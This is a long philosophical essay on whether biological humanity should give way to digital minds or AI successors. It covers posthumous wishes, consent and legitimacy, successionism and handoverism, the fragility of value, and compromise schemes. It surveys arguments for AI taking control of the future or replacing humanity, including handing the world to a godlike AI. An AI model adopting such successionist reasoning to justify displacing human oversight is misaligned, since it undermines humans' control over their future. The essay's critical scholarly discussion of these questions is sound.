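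People often want something only on the condition that they still want it when the time comes. Somebody who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. Likewise, if a boy wants to ride a roller coaster because he expects to enjoy it, his wish lapses when he stops caring for roller coasters. But Parfit notes that other wishes have no such condition. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. When a woman on a train tells him her ambitions, he wants her to succeed even though he knows he will soon stop thinking about her.

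A person's wish about what happens after her death can't depend on her still having it then. The boy lost his wish because he came to dislike roller coasters, but someone who dies wanting humanity to continue never changed her mind. If her descendants prefer a digital future, they may have seen something she missed, but they haven't withdrawn her wish.

Joel Feinberg argued that people have interests that survive them. In an example that Lukas borrows, Judy spends thirty years building an institution to promote her ideals. It collapses in disgrace a month before she dies, and her friends hide the news from her. If the collapse was bad for Judy although she never knew of it, it is hard to see why it would have been harmless a month after her death, when she would have been equally unaware of it.

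This raises the question of who is harmed, since Judy no longer exists after her death. George Pitcher answered that the victim is the living Judy. The later collapse makes it true that, while she was alive, she was working for a cause that would fail. It does not act backward in time to cause her pain. Pitcher compared this to how the world's destruction during the next presidency would make the current president the second-to-last president. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, similarly holds that a fulfilled desire benefits a person at the time she has the desire.

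Pitcher shows that posthumous harm makes sense but doesn't show that it is large. If wishes counted only by their strength, the wishes of the dead could outweigh those of the living. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a man, Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only strength counted, Tom should keep the house because of a wish his sister no longer has.

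He then imagines a choice between two worlds. In one, living beings have the pleasant experiences they want. In the other, everyone is dead, but the things they wanted to exist are still there. If wishes count in proportion to their strength, and the dead wanted those things strongly enough, the second world is better. People who find this absurd can still respect a deathbed promise, but they need a reason to give the wishes of the dead less weight than those of the living.

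### Wishes about what other people get

Some philosophers would leave out certain wishes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's short online entry *Preference*, he wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim vote for the pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts their votes, each admired swimmer's interest counts once through his own vote and again through his admirers' votes, while the interest of an actor without admirers counts only once.

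Dworkin's deeper concern was equality. He thought a person's share of what a society has to offer should not depend on how much other people like him. Bernard Williams gave an extreme case, in which a large majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, so a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare answered that real prejudice is never strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang (2000) replies in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that a large enough majority will outweigh that suffering, however weak each person's prejudice is.

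The same could happen to digital minds. Suppose a million of them exist in 2100 and each would lose 50 units of well-being if humans deleted it, for a total loss of 50 million units. If 8 billion humans wanted them gone, a wish worth just over 0.00625 units to each human would justify the deletion. This is a good reason to give hostile wishes no weight, however many people share them.

The wish for humanity to continue less clearly belongs in the same category. Almost any wish about the year 3000 is "external" in Rønnow-Rasmussen's sense, because its object is something other than the experiences of the person who has it. But he points out that wishes of this kind, such as wanting one's daughters to be happy whether or not one will know about it, are among those people are least willing to give up. Dworkin's distinction is about who gets what, so whether the wish belongs in that category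 depends on why a person wants humanity to continue.

If someone wants humanity to survive only because future humans would have good lives, her wish is external, meaning that it concerns what others get. Counting both her wish and their welfare would count the same good twice. A language teacher's wish for her language to survive is partly personal, since she wants her own work to last. The wish of someone who loves humanity as a whole, and would mourn it even if digital minds were happier, is neither clearly external nor clearly personal. It doesn't repeat anyone else's interest, so counting it isn't double counting. But if it can be satisfied only by preventing digital minds from existing or denying them resources, it also affects what others get.

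Dworkin's concern for equality would then apply to minds that already exist, for the same reason it protects Williams's minority. It is harder to apply to minds that nobody has created yet, because they have no present share that we could take away. One proposal is that fulfilling a person's wish benefits her only if she wants the thing for her own sake. On that test, most people's wishes for humanity, however admirable, would not count towards their own welfare.

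### Twelve and a half units

Suppose that fulfilled wishes do benefit the people who have them. A digital future will have 10 trillion inhabitants over its history, each of whom gains 0.01 units of well-being from it, and all 8 billion people now alive oppose it. The inhabitants' total gain is

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 100 billion units,

and dividing by the number of opponents gives

100 billion / 8 billion = 12.5 units.

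The frustration of each present person's wish must therefore cost her more than 12.5 units if the opponents are to prevail.

If a unit is the value of one good year of life, each inhabitant gains less than four days, while each opponent would have to lose the equivalent of twelve and a half years. A frustrated wish about the year 3000 could hardly be that bad for someone who will never learn of it. But the table shows that the figure changes enormously with the assumptions. Each row changes only the assumption listed.

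| Assumption | Weight each opposing wish must exceed |
|---|---|
| As stated | 12.5 units |
| A billion billion inhabitants | 1.25 million units |
| 40% of people favour the future as strongly as 60% oppose it | 62.5 units |
| Only the wishes of the 1 person in 1,000 who has worked for humanity's survival count | 12,500 units |
| Forty generations of 8 billion oppose it, and the dead count in full | About 0.31 units |
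| Creating people with good lives is no gain | 0 |

The number of inhabitants has the widest range. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) reports estimates of the expected number of future people that start at about 100 trillion. Estimates that allow for space settlement or digital life run from a billion billion to 1 followed by 45 zeros. With numbers this large, our wishes could not affect the total, and measuring how much people care would have little point.

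The bottom row depends on a dispute about population ethics. The digital minds will exist only if somebody creates them, so their "gain" is the value of having a life at all. Barrett and Schmidt describe person-affecting views on which bringing new people into existence is neither good nor bad. If these views are right, the minds' gain is no reason to create them, and any real loss to people now is enough reason not to. If the same 10 trillion minds would exist either way but be slightly better off in one case, their gain would count even on these views.

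Someone could also accept that each inhabitant gains but deny that the gains add up. On the non-aggregative views that Barrett and Schmidt mention, a larger harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others. The teacher who loses her life's work might have a complaint worth 5 units. Since no inhabitant has a claim worth more than 0.01, her complaint would take priority, even though the inhabitants' gains total 12.5.

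How long people hold a wish may also matter. Parfit considers the idea that fulfilling a strong desire counts for more the longer the desire lasts. If somebody opposes the digital future for fifty years and each year counts separately, 0.25 units a year would reach the threshold. But this would give more weight to the wishes of people who died old than to the same wishes of people who died young, which seems a strange way to decide what the year 3000 should be like.

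### A right to be asked

People alive today may have a claim to a fair part in decisions about humanity's future, however little their wishes add to the value of that future. In the same way, a court has to hear the defendant even if the judge is certain that nothing he says will change the verdict. The claim can't be to individual consent, because if each of 8 billion people had a veto, someone would block building a digital civilisation and someone would also block permanently forbidding one.

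Barrett and Schmidt treat this as a question of legitimacy, the right to rule. They describe three common accounts, in which a state gets that right from the consent of the people it governs, from laws it can justify to all reasonable citizens, or from a fair democratic procedure. They think legitimacy conflicts more sharply with concern for the far future than justice, equality or freedom does, because citizens generally don't consent to policies for the far future, agree with them or vote for them.

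The conflict is milder for some policies than others. A programme to prevent pandemics protects present people as well as future ones, so a government could justify it to both. The government would have much more trouble justifying the replacement of biological humanity to people who love humanity and expect to gain nothing from the change.

Barrett and Schmidt attribute to Ross Mittiga the view that governments may legitimately use emergency powers against climate change that would be illegitimate in normal times. Someone might defend emergency powers in the same way when 100 billion units of well-being are at stake. Barrett and Schmidt answer that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good, although many think it can lose its legitimacy by behaving badly. They also warn that a permanent emergency invites abuse of power and could fix mistaken values in place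 for a very long time.

In a related argument, John Halstead, whom they also cite, claims that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that when the moral stakes are very high, we should use whichever political procedure gives the best results, even if it is undemocratic. But someone has to judge which procedure that is, and the table suggests that she could easily go wrong by choosing the wrong population ethics, even if her arithmetic is right. A vote would stop her from imposing her theory on everyone else, though it would not correct the theory.

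### The living and those who come after

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it but must not ruin it for the next holder, and that the dead have no rights over it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that period, and that no generation should take on debts it could not repay in that time.

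On this view, the woman has a claim to a say in what happens now, but not in what happens in the year 3000. If her generation banned digital minds in 2030, the ban would lapse in 2049 unless the people then alive renewed it. Her grandchildren would have no duty to follow her wish, even if Pitcher is right that ignoring it would be bad for her.

Madison replied that generations are not so separate. Some debts pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, and he thought it fair for those generations to help repay the debts. He also feared disorder if all laws and property rights expired at once, and suggested that people tacitly accept the laws they choose not to repeal.

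His last suggestion works only for things that people can repeal. Ludvig Beckman, whose work Barrett and Schmidt discuss, argues that present governments don't rule over future people at all, because future people can change whatever laws we make. That is a good answer about a tax code, but it fails for the end of biological humanity, which nobody in the year 3000 could vote to reverse. Tyler John, by contrast, holds that whatever makes a government answerable to its citizens, such as its power to coerce or dominate them, also makes it answerable to later generations.

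If John is right, present people's approval is not enough for decisions that can't be undone. Future people can't consent, so Barrett and Schmidt suggest that governments might appeal to hypothetical consent. But whichever beings came to exist would presumably consent to the policy that created them, so hypothetical consent doesn't settle who should exist.

Jefferson's idea of usufruct suggests a more modest rule of leaving later people able to choose. This is hard to do, because every generation binds the next in some way, even when it tries not to. For example, keeping both a human and a digital future possible would require somebody to go on having human children. If people in the year 2700 no longer wanted any, they could fairly ask why our preference for open options should oblige them to have some.

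One recent proposal would require public approval for one such decision, whether to develop superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Both conditions must be met, so a project that every scientist considered safe would still have to wait if the public did not want it. Under this proposal, public support is part of what would make the project permissible, not just a sign that it is safe.

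The statement doesn't specify who the public is, how large a majority would be strong enough, or how often to ask. Jefferson's argument is relevant to how often. If the public says no in 2030, people in 2049 can ask again, but they can't reverse a yes whose result is irreversible. This is a reason to require more support for going ahead than for waiting. The extra support required should still have a limit, because waiting is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

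## Whether successors with different values would be a loss

A vote on superintelligence would also be a vote on whether humanity should have successors, meaning biological or artificial beings that take over from us in shaping the future. Suppose the successors would harm nobody but would want different things from us. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with MacAskill, has described two opposing reactions. On "humanity forever" views, a great future carries on our values and stays recognisably human. To people with these views, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about, even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing we would find offensive. On the opposing views, a great future has to differ radically from life today, in its values and perhaps in who lives there.

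Both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they may not notice how much they disagree until somebody asks what should happen afterwards. People on the first side would mourn the digital future, while those on the second might find another thousand years of families and careers unambitious. Moorhouse warns that a world worth only a small fraction of the best possible one could still be far better than ours. Its joy and discovery would be real, even though any human future can look tiny beside the best one.

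### Worthy successors

People who welcome successors usually set conditions. In *Martin Rees* and other episodes of his podcast The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella asks researchers what should come after humanity and how to define and create a "worthy successor". Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, thinks humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. He thinks we should step aside if the new beings are conscious.

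Whether the successors would be conscious is a question of fact, and their claiming to be conscious would not settle it, just as it would not for Agar's uploaded copies. Suppose a conscious successor civilisation would be worth 150 units, an unconscious one nothing and a human future 100. Stepping aside then has the higher expected value only if the chance that the successors would be conscious exceeds two-thirds. If humanity also has 20 units of particular value, as in the earlier illustration of Cohen's bias, that chance must exceed 80%.

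Consciousness can't be the only condition for a good successor, because a conscious successor might enjoy cruelty. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that doesn't share its makers' values, would be morally valuable. His question could be about whether the AI's own welfare matters or about whether it would use control of the future well. A dog's suffering matters, but a dog is unfit to decide the long-term future. A machine that felt nothing might still run a world full of happy people. A being's moral importance gives us reason to treat it well, but before we give it control, we need to know what it would do with the future.

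### Descendants without DNA

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson writes that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs are our descendants and that we should therefore indulge them. His argument doesn't require AIs to be better than we are.

Hanson means this literally. As he presents the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later things that it causes to resemble it and to share its tendency to produce more like itself. A kicked pebble that knocks other pebbles the same way has descendants, though friction soon stops them. A novelist's descendants include her novels and the writers they influence. He says that human evolution has been mainly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, and that AIs are now inheriting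 nearly everything in our culture that they can. He regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding what we pass on.

One reader objects that biologists use "descendant" for biological offspring. Hanson could give up the word and keep his point about cultural inheritance. Another reader raises the more serious objection that Hanson never explains why we should care about descendants of this kind. Hanson concludes that AIs deserve our indulgence because evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. But evolution also gave lions a tendency to kill cubs, so an evolved tendency alone doesn't justify acting on it. It is also unclear whether our tendency to indulge descendants extends to AIs, since our instincts and traditions lead us to care about children.

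Hanson's own criteria for which descendants are worth indulging also raise a problem for his view. Such descendants should inherit many of our features, need our support, be likely to spread widely and do little harm to our other descendants. An AI that left no room for human children would do badly on the last criterion. People alive when it is built would also have to live alongside it, so they would have as much reason to be wary of it as to indulge it.

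The argument works better as a demand for consistency. Hanson expects human values to keep drifting, so our great-great-grandchildren may want things that would appal us, yet hardly anyone thinks this entitles us to control them. If we can tolerate strange values in biological descendants, strange values alone can't make AI successors intolerable. A critic needs another reason to treat the two differently, such as Williams's loyalty to humanity or a belief that AIs feel nothing.

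### How easily value is lost

The other difference, according to Yudkowsky, is how far AI values could be from ours. He thinks even a small distance might be too much. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that any future that does not inherit human values reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky calls value fragile because it has several components, and losing just one can ruin everything. Successors who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Those who did not care about contact with reality might live inside machines that fed them pleasant illusions, and those who did not care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

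Carlsmith traces the more general argument to a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it. Parents who care only about their children's happiness will still help them make friends, because friends help make children happy. A successor that could design minds from scratch would have far more options, and the happiest minds it could make might not need friends. The harder it searched for happiness, the less reason we would have to expect friendship too. At the extreme, the future it preferred might be no better by our standards than one picked at random.

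How much is lost also depends on how different goods combine. Suppose a successor has 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure and novelty. The value of the result might be the product of the two amounts or their sum.

| Pleasure / novelty | Value if the goods multiply | Value if the goods add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 60 / 40 | 2,400 | 100 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 100 |

If a future's value is the product of goods such as pleasure and novelty, a successor that ignores novelty destroys all the value, but one that cares a bit too much about pleasure loses only 4%. If the value is their sum, neither loses anything. Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. In all three, the successor completely lacks one of our concerns. Yudkowsky sometimes goes further, suggesting that value would fall rapidly if anyone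 altered an exact description of worthwhile happiness. His examples don't establish this, though it may be true.

### Whether other humans are a threat too

Carlsmith is interested in what follows if value is that fragile. The argument is not specific to machines, so he asks how many human beings would also fail by its standard. The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Some agent will become powerful enough to reshape the whole future, and will push it as far as possible towards what that agent wants.
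2. Under that much pressure, even small departures from my values leave almost nothing that I value.
3. Other people's values differ from mine, and would still differ after reflection.
4. So a future that another person shaped would be almost worthless to me.

The third step has a good deal of support. Carlsmith has friends who would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be ruined. Classical utilitarians agree about most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco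 Bay Area and end in towns far apart. Many people's wishes are also partly selfish, and two thorough egoists want entirely different futures.

Yudkowsky argues that AIs would go wrong because nothing corrects unusual goals the way failed predictions correct false beliefs. A mind that reflects on its values can therefore settle in many different places. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument does not apply to humans. Humans' values start out closer to one another's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to end up in the same place.

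By the same reasoning, my future self is a threat too, because my values may shift slightly if I read a book, fall in love or have indigestion. On this view, only my present self could safely rule the universe. Carlsmith calls this distrust of everyone else a deeper atheism. He doesn't endorse it or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. He wants to show where the premises lead unless someone modifies them.

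The third premise is the obvious one to modify. If humans would agree after reflection, they have nothing to fear from one another. Carlsmith calls the claim that they would agree a strong and convenient empirical one that still needs a defence. Ana and Ben disagreed about the best future despite accepting the same moral theory, which suggests that the defence would have to be detailed.

The second step looks weaker. Most people want other people to get some of what they want too. If a stranger ruled the galaxies and sincerely wanted my life to go well by my standards, it would matter much less that she preferred opera and I preferred football. This depends on choosing the right stranger, and on whether she would still care about me after reflecting on her own values. Even selfish people may be easy to satisfy together. Suppose everybody wanted plenty of good food and did not care whether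 anyone else starved. They would share no goal, but they could all welcome a machine that fed everyone. Carlsmith adds that if limited wants make humans safer for one another, designers could try to give AIs limited wants too.

He puts most weight on the first step. Humans have never shared a single set of values, and they can live together partly because no one has enough power to impose their own. An all-powerful neighbour would be frightening for the same reasons as an all-powerful AI. On this view, the problem is at least as much about the balance of power as about values.

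A reader of the essay adds that newcomers with different values need not make anyone worse off. Every birth brings another person whose values differ from ours and reduces our share of power, but few people would selfishly prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion. An argument against AI successors that also applies to ordinary population growth is probably flawed. The reader accepts that the conclusion would change if the AIs were warlike or banded together against humans.

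The comparison is useful, but babies grow up to be roughly as powerful as everyone else. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among many AIs would do little for humans who had nothing to trade and couldn't defend themselves. If all the power belonged to beings who didn't care about us, we could expect to be treated badly. People with good values would therefore need some power, though not all of it.

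Someone who accepts Carlsmith's comparison and is sure that other humans' values pose no such threat has a reason to ask whether AI values would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks. If they remain sure that AI values would be that dangerous, they have a reason to worry more about people.

### The argument over "AI successionism"

In 2026 these questions reached a wider public under a new name, successionism. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which called for a new humanism, defined AI successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values. In their view, we should hand over the world to AI even if that means our extinction. The statistician Olle Häggström has also written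 about successionism.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) discusses an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Davis calls us a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer before the main system takes over. Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that Elon Musk posted in October that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". Many readers understood him to want machines to replace us. His words are compatible with that, but he did not say what should happen to humans.

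Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the name misleads people by drawing attention to those who want new, separate machines to displace us, and away from a larger group in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over. People in the larger group hope to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts both groups as "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to quarrel in public about which kind of replacement is best.

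Torres divides the programme into two steps, creating a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. Some people favour the first and reject the second, hoping that humans and posthumans will coexist. Torres finds this implausible because humans would contribute nothing to a posthuman economy and would use resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

That may be a good prediction, but it is poor evidence of what anyone wants. Someone who hopes for coexistence and wrongly expects it to last is naive, but she does not favour extinction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that humans should die out, and bases the charge on what a posthuman world would be like. The evidence about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is mixed. According to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in 2017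 that humans could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. More recently he said that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people and "not entities to replace them".

The distinction Torres wants to play down could still matter a great deal to someone choosing between the two outcomes. Someone whose friends became the first digital minds, uploaded with their memories and affections intact, might think she had lost very little, but she might think she had lost everyone if those minds were strangers made in a laboratory. A person who loves the biological species would see less difference, since it disappears in both cases.

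*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of successionism psychologically. People who build a technology they believe could be disastrous feel a tension between their work and their fears. This makes them receptive to any story, including successionism, in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. If this is right, some AI researchers' belief in successionism is weak evidence that it is true. But the explanation doesn't show that successionism is false, and people who fear replacement also have motives for their beliefs.

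Much of the quarrel runs together disagreements of different kinds, which call for different sorts of argument.

| Question | Kind | What could change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Would successors be conscious? | Fact | A better theory of consciousness |
| Would posthumans let humans live on? | Fact | Evidence about the posthumans' aims and needs |
| Does inheriting our culture give AIs a claim on us? | Value | Cases in which people resemble us but we owe them nothing |
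| Is it a loss if humanity ends and better-off minds follow? | Value | Reflection on what we value in humanity |
| May some people hand over control for everyone? | Consent | An account of who has to agree, and how |

Proof that the digital minds were conscious might persuade Rees to step aside, but it would not persuade someone who loves humanity for its own sake. Nor would it settle whether Rees could step aside on that person's behalf.

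### Handing over control

Teslo's essay centres on consent, and is mostly about people who want humanity to survive. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her he could see no future for humanity except under the rule of an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard such a "handover" as one of the better possibilities. She asks what democracy would mean after it, and where most of humanity would get the chance to agree to it.

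In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander rejects successionism, in which AIs take over against human interests, but defends "handoverism", in which humans put their own interests first and decide that well-aligned AIs in positions of control would serve those interests best. He regards the state as a service provider. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people do, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

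Alexander proposes several arrangements that give AI increasing power. In one, a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president against human politicians. He asks whether you would vote for it if it were wiser than they are, could not lie, wanted only to serve people and had policies closer to yours. In a stronger version, which Teslo thinks Alexander favours, people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

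These proposals raise different problems of consent. Voters choose the AI president, and if they can remove it at the next election, they give up no more control than they would to any president. A godlike AI might also take power after a vote, but nobody could be sure of removing it later. Teslo doubts that we could ever establish that it is benevolent, but this objection is factual and might have a technical answer.

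She also objects that even in the hopeful version of a handover, people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. If deciding together how to live is part of what makes a human future good, they would lose something even if they had all agreed to the handover and the AI governed perfectly. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection assumes that government is valuable only for what it delivers. Few people want to help collect rubbish, but many want to help decide what their society will become, much as parents may want to bring up their own children even if a professional would do it better.

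Alexander's best reply is that keeping humans in charge may still leave most people without power. Today a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers who will obey him. If machines replaced both, a president with a few accomplices could seize power and perhaps hold it forever. Alexander therefore suggests giving military AIs their own commitment to democracy, so that they would refuse orders to help seize power. People could then still vote governments in and out, but their power to do so would ultimately depend on the machines' values.

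## What to do when the standards disagree

Somebody has to decide what values such machines will have, and people will probably still disagree then about what makes a future good. They could act without settling the disagreement by postponing the largest decisions, dividing the universe among themselves, weighing each standard by how likely it is to be right, or letting each generation approve only the next change.

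### Keeping options open

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take its time to work out which future it wants. He calls this period the long reflection in his book *The Precipice*, as quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites suggested lengths from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years. Throughout this period, people could debate the digital future without being able to commit humanity to it.

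MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, offers a broader idea, viatopia, which is a state of society that is on course for a future close to the best, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go. Similarly, a society could seek peace, scientific knowledge, material plenty and a low risk of catastrophe, which would help it towards almost any goal. It should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. MacAskill adds that this reflection might not need to last long, because AI could do so much thinking so quickly.

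He contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which past thinkers have done badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. One commenter asks when aiming for viatopia would mean doing anything different from solving urgent problems, since both would favour peace and plenty. The two probably differ most clearly over irreversible steps that solve a problem now, such as handing power to a capable AI to end a war. A society aiming for viatopia would have a reason to hesitate even if the AI could certainly end the war.

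In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose that a society will end up either human or digital. One person scores the digital future 100 and the human one 20, and another does the reverse. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 to each, the society is a viatopia for both of them as long as the chance of a digital future is between 37.5% and 62.5%. But if each scores the other's favourite at 0, the chance must be exactly 50%. Keeping options open therefore works best for people whose standards don't differ too much.

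The proposal also favours idealized endorsement, because it assumes that people's values will be better after reflection. Someone who thinks present wishes should decide has little reason to set up a process that may replace them. MacAskill wants better arguments to win out over time, but the AI researcher Wei Dai replies in a comment that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast worried that moral change might be a random walk, so that if we have been lucky so far, another thousand years of it could leave us worse off. MacAskill answered that good arguments influence what people believe, but only weakly. Waiting gives those arguments more time to change people's values, but fashion and propaganda would also have more time to do so.

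Hanson argues that holding back change would itself alter people's values. Many small choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People who grew up in a static society devoted to debating values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

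Participants in an online discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* point out that human societies hardly changed for most of prehistory. One suggests allowing every change that people could in principle reverse, however hard that would be. Another replies that, with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so this rule might forbid very little. A stricter rule would soon meet resistance. One participant doubts that people would fund Alzheimer's research but accept a ban, lasting thousands of years, on treatments that extend life beyond 120. Prehistoric societies are a poor precedent for such a ban, because nobody had to stop them from using treatments they knew how to make.

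A pause can also prejudge the question it is meant to leave open. MacAskill has suggested that people might enhance their intelligence before reflecting. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that whether to enhance ourselves is one of the main questions the reflection would have to answer. If people stay as they are, the pause favours those who want humanity to continue in its present form, since they get what they want for as long as it lasts. A pause of a million years would give them most of what they wanted before the debate ended.

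### Dividing the universe

Dividing up space could give both sides most of what they want. In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group, the total utilitarians, wants the largest possible total of well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies that civilisation can reach. Each group would get a future close to the best by its own standard, because one galaxy is plenty for the majority and the utilitarians would lose only a tiny fraction of the total by giving it up.

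Bostrom described a similar preserve for humanity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while considering what goal to give an AI far more capable than we are. One option is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. This goal follows stance-independent value, so it needs a fallback in case no such value exists. It could also kill us, because if the right act is to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might take our bodies apart and use the matter to make something that feels more pleasure than we do.

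Bostrom's other option is to tell the AI to choose whichever morally permissible act humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer. This applies idealized endorsement only within moral limits, so it protects us only if morality leaves some latitude. A strict consequentialist thinks it leaves none, because only the best act is permissible. Bostrom was inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and their descendants even if morality required using every galaxy to produce pleasure. About a hundred billion other galaxies would remain for that purpose, so the loss would be proportionally tiny. He acknowledged that anyone who prefers this does not give morality absolute priority.

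A bargain of this kind depends on the approval of whoever has power when it takes place. Impartial value gets a share only if at least one of those people cares about it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this becomes less likely as fewer people hold power. The timing also matters because people may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. A person today might be satisfied with a long and comfortable life, which would take a tiny share of the universe's resources. Once she was rich enough to have that anyway, she might want as many galaxies as she could get, for shrines to herself or copies of herself.

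The gains also depend on the parties wanting different things. Ana and Ben disagreed about whether serene or ecstatic minds were better, but both want every galaxy, so splitting the galaxies would leave each far short of the best future. They could do better if some kind of mind were almost ideal by both standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create minds that have both. But two groups who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

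Keeping people with different values far apart does not satisfy someone who objects to what others do anywhere. Suppose a woman thinks it terrible to create minds that enjoy serving their makers. She would still object to a trillion such minds in Andromeda even if she were given the Milky Way. If hardly anyone else cared about these minds and treating them better took few resources, she could trade some of her own resources for their better treatment. But if their makers valued the servitude itself, no division would satisfy both sides. And if most people shared her view, they might ban the practice everywhere, and the minority would lose what it valued most. Whether such a ban is unjust depends on whether the minds' enjoyment of their work makes the practice acceptable, which is a question the bargain was supposed to avoid.

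Her concern also makes her easy to threaten. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat a great many. If he pays, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Suppose that people use 2% of all resources to carry out such threats, and that by Bob's standard each unit they use does 30 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. If a future without threats is worth 1 to him, this one is worth

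0.98 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38.

If the share rose to about 3.2%, the future would be worth nothing to him. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people willing to make them could gradually take over the resources of people who were not. Moorhouse and MacAskill think society should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they are not sure that all parties would accept a legal system that did so, or that such a system would last.

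### Weighing standards by how likely they are to be right

Someone who cannot choose between the standards could calculate an expected value for each future, as in the umbrella example. She would weight the future's value under each standard by how likely she thinks that standard is to be right.

Suppose she has 99% credence in present endorsement, by which the human future is worth 100 and the digital one nothing. She has 1% credence in an impartial standard that adds up the happiness of every mind. By that standard, the digital future is worth a million and the human one practically nothing in comparison.

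| Future | Present endorsement (99%) | Impartial total (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Digital | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The digital future wins by about a hundred to one, even though she is almost certain it is worthless. It would still win if her credence in the impartial standard were only 0.02%.

The method therefore favours whichever standard implies the highest stakes, usually one that adds up value across enormous numbers of minds. Error theory, the view that nothing has value, has no influence on the result. Even if the woman thought it was 90% likely to be true, it would give both futures a score of zero, so the comparison would depend entirely on the other standards.

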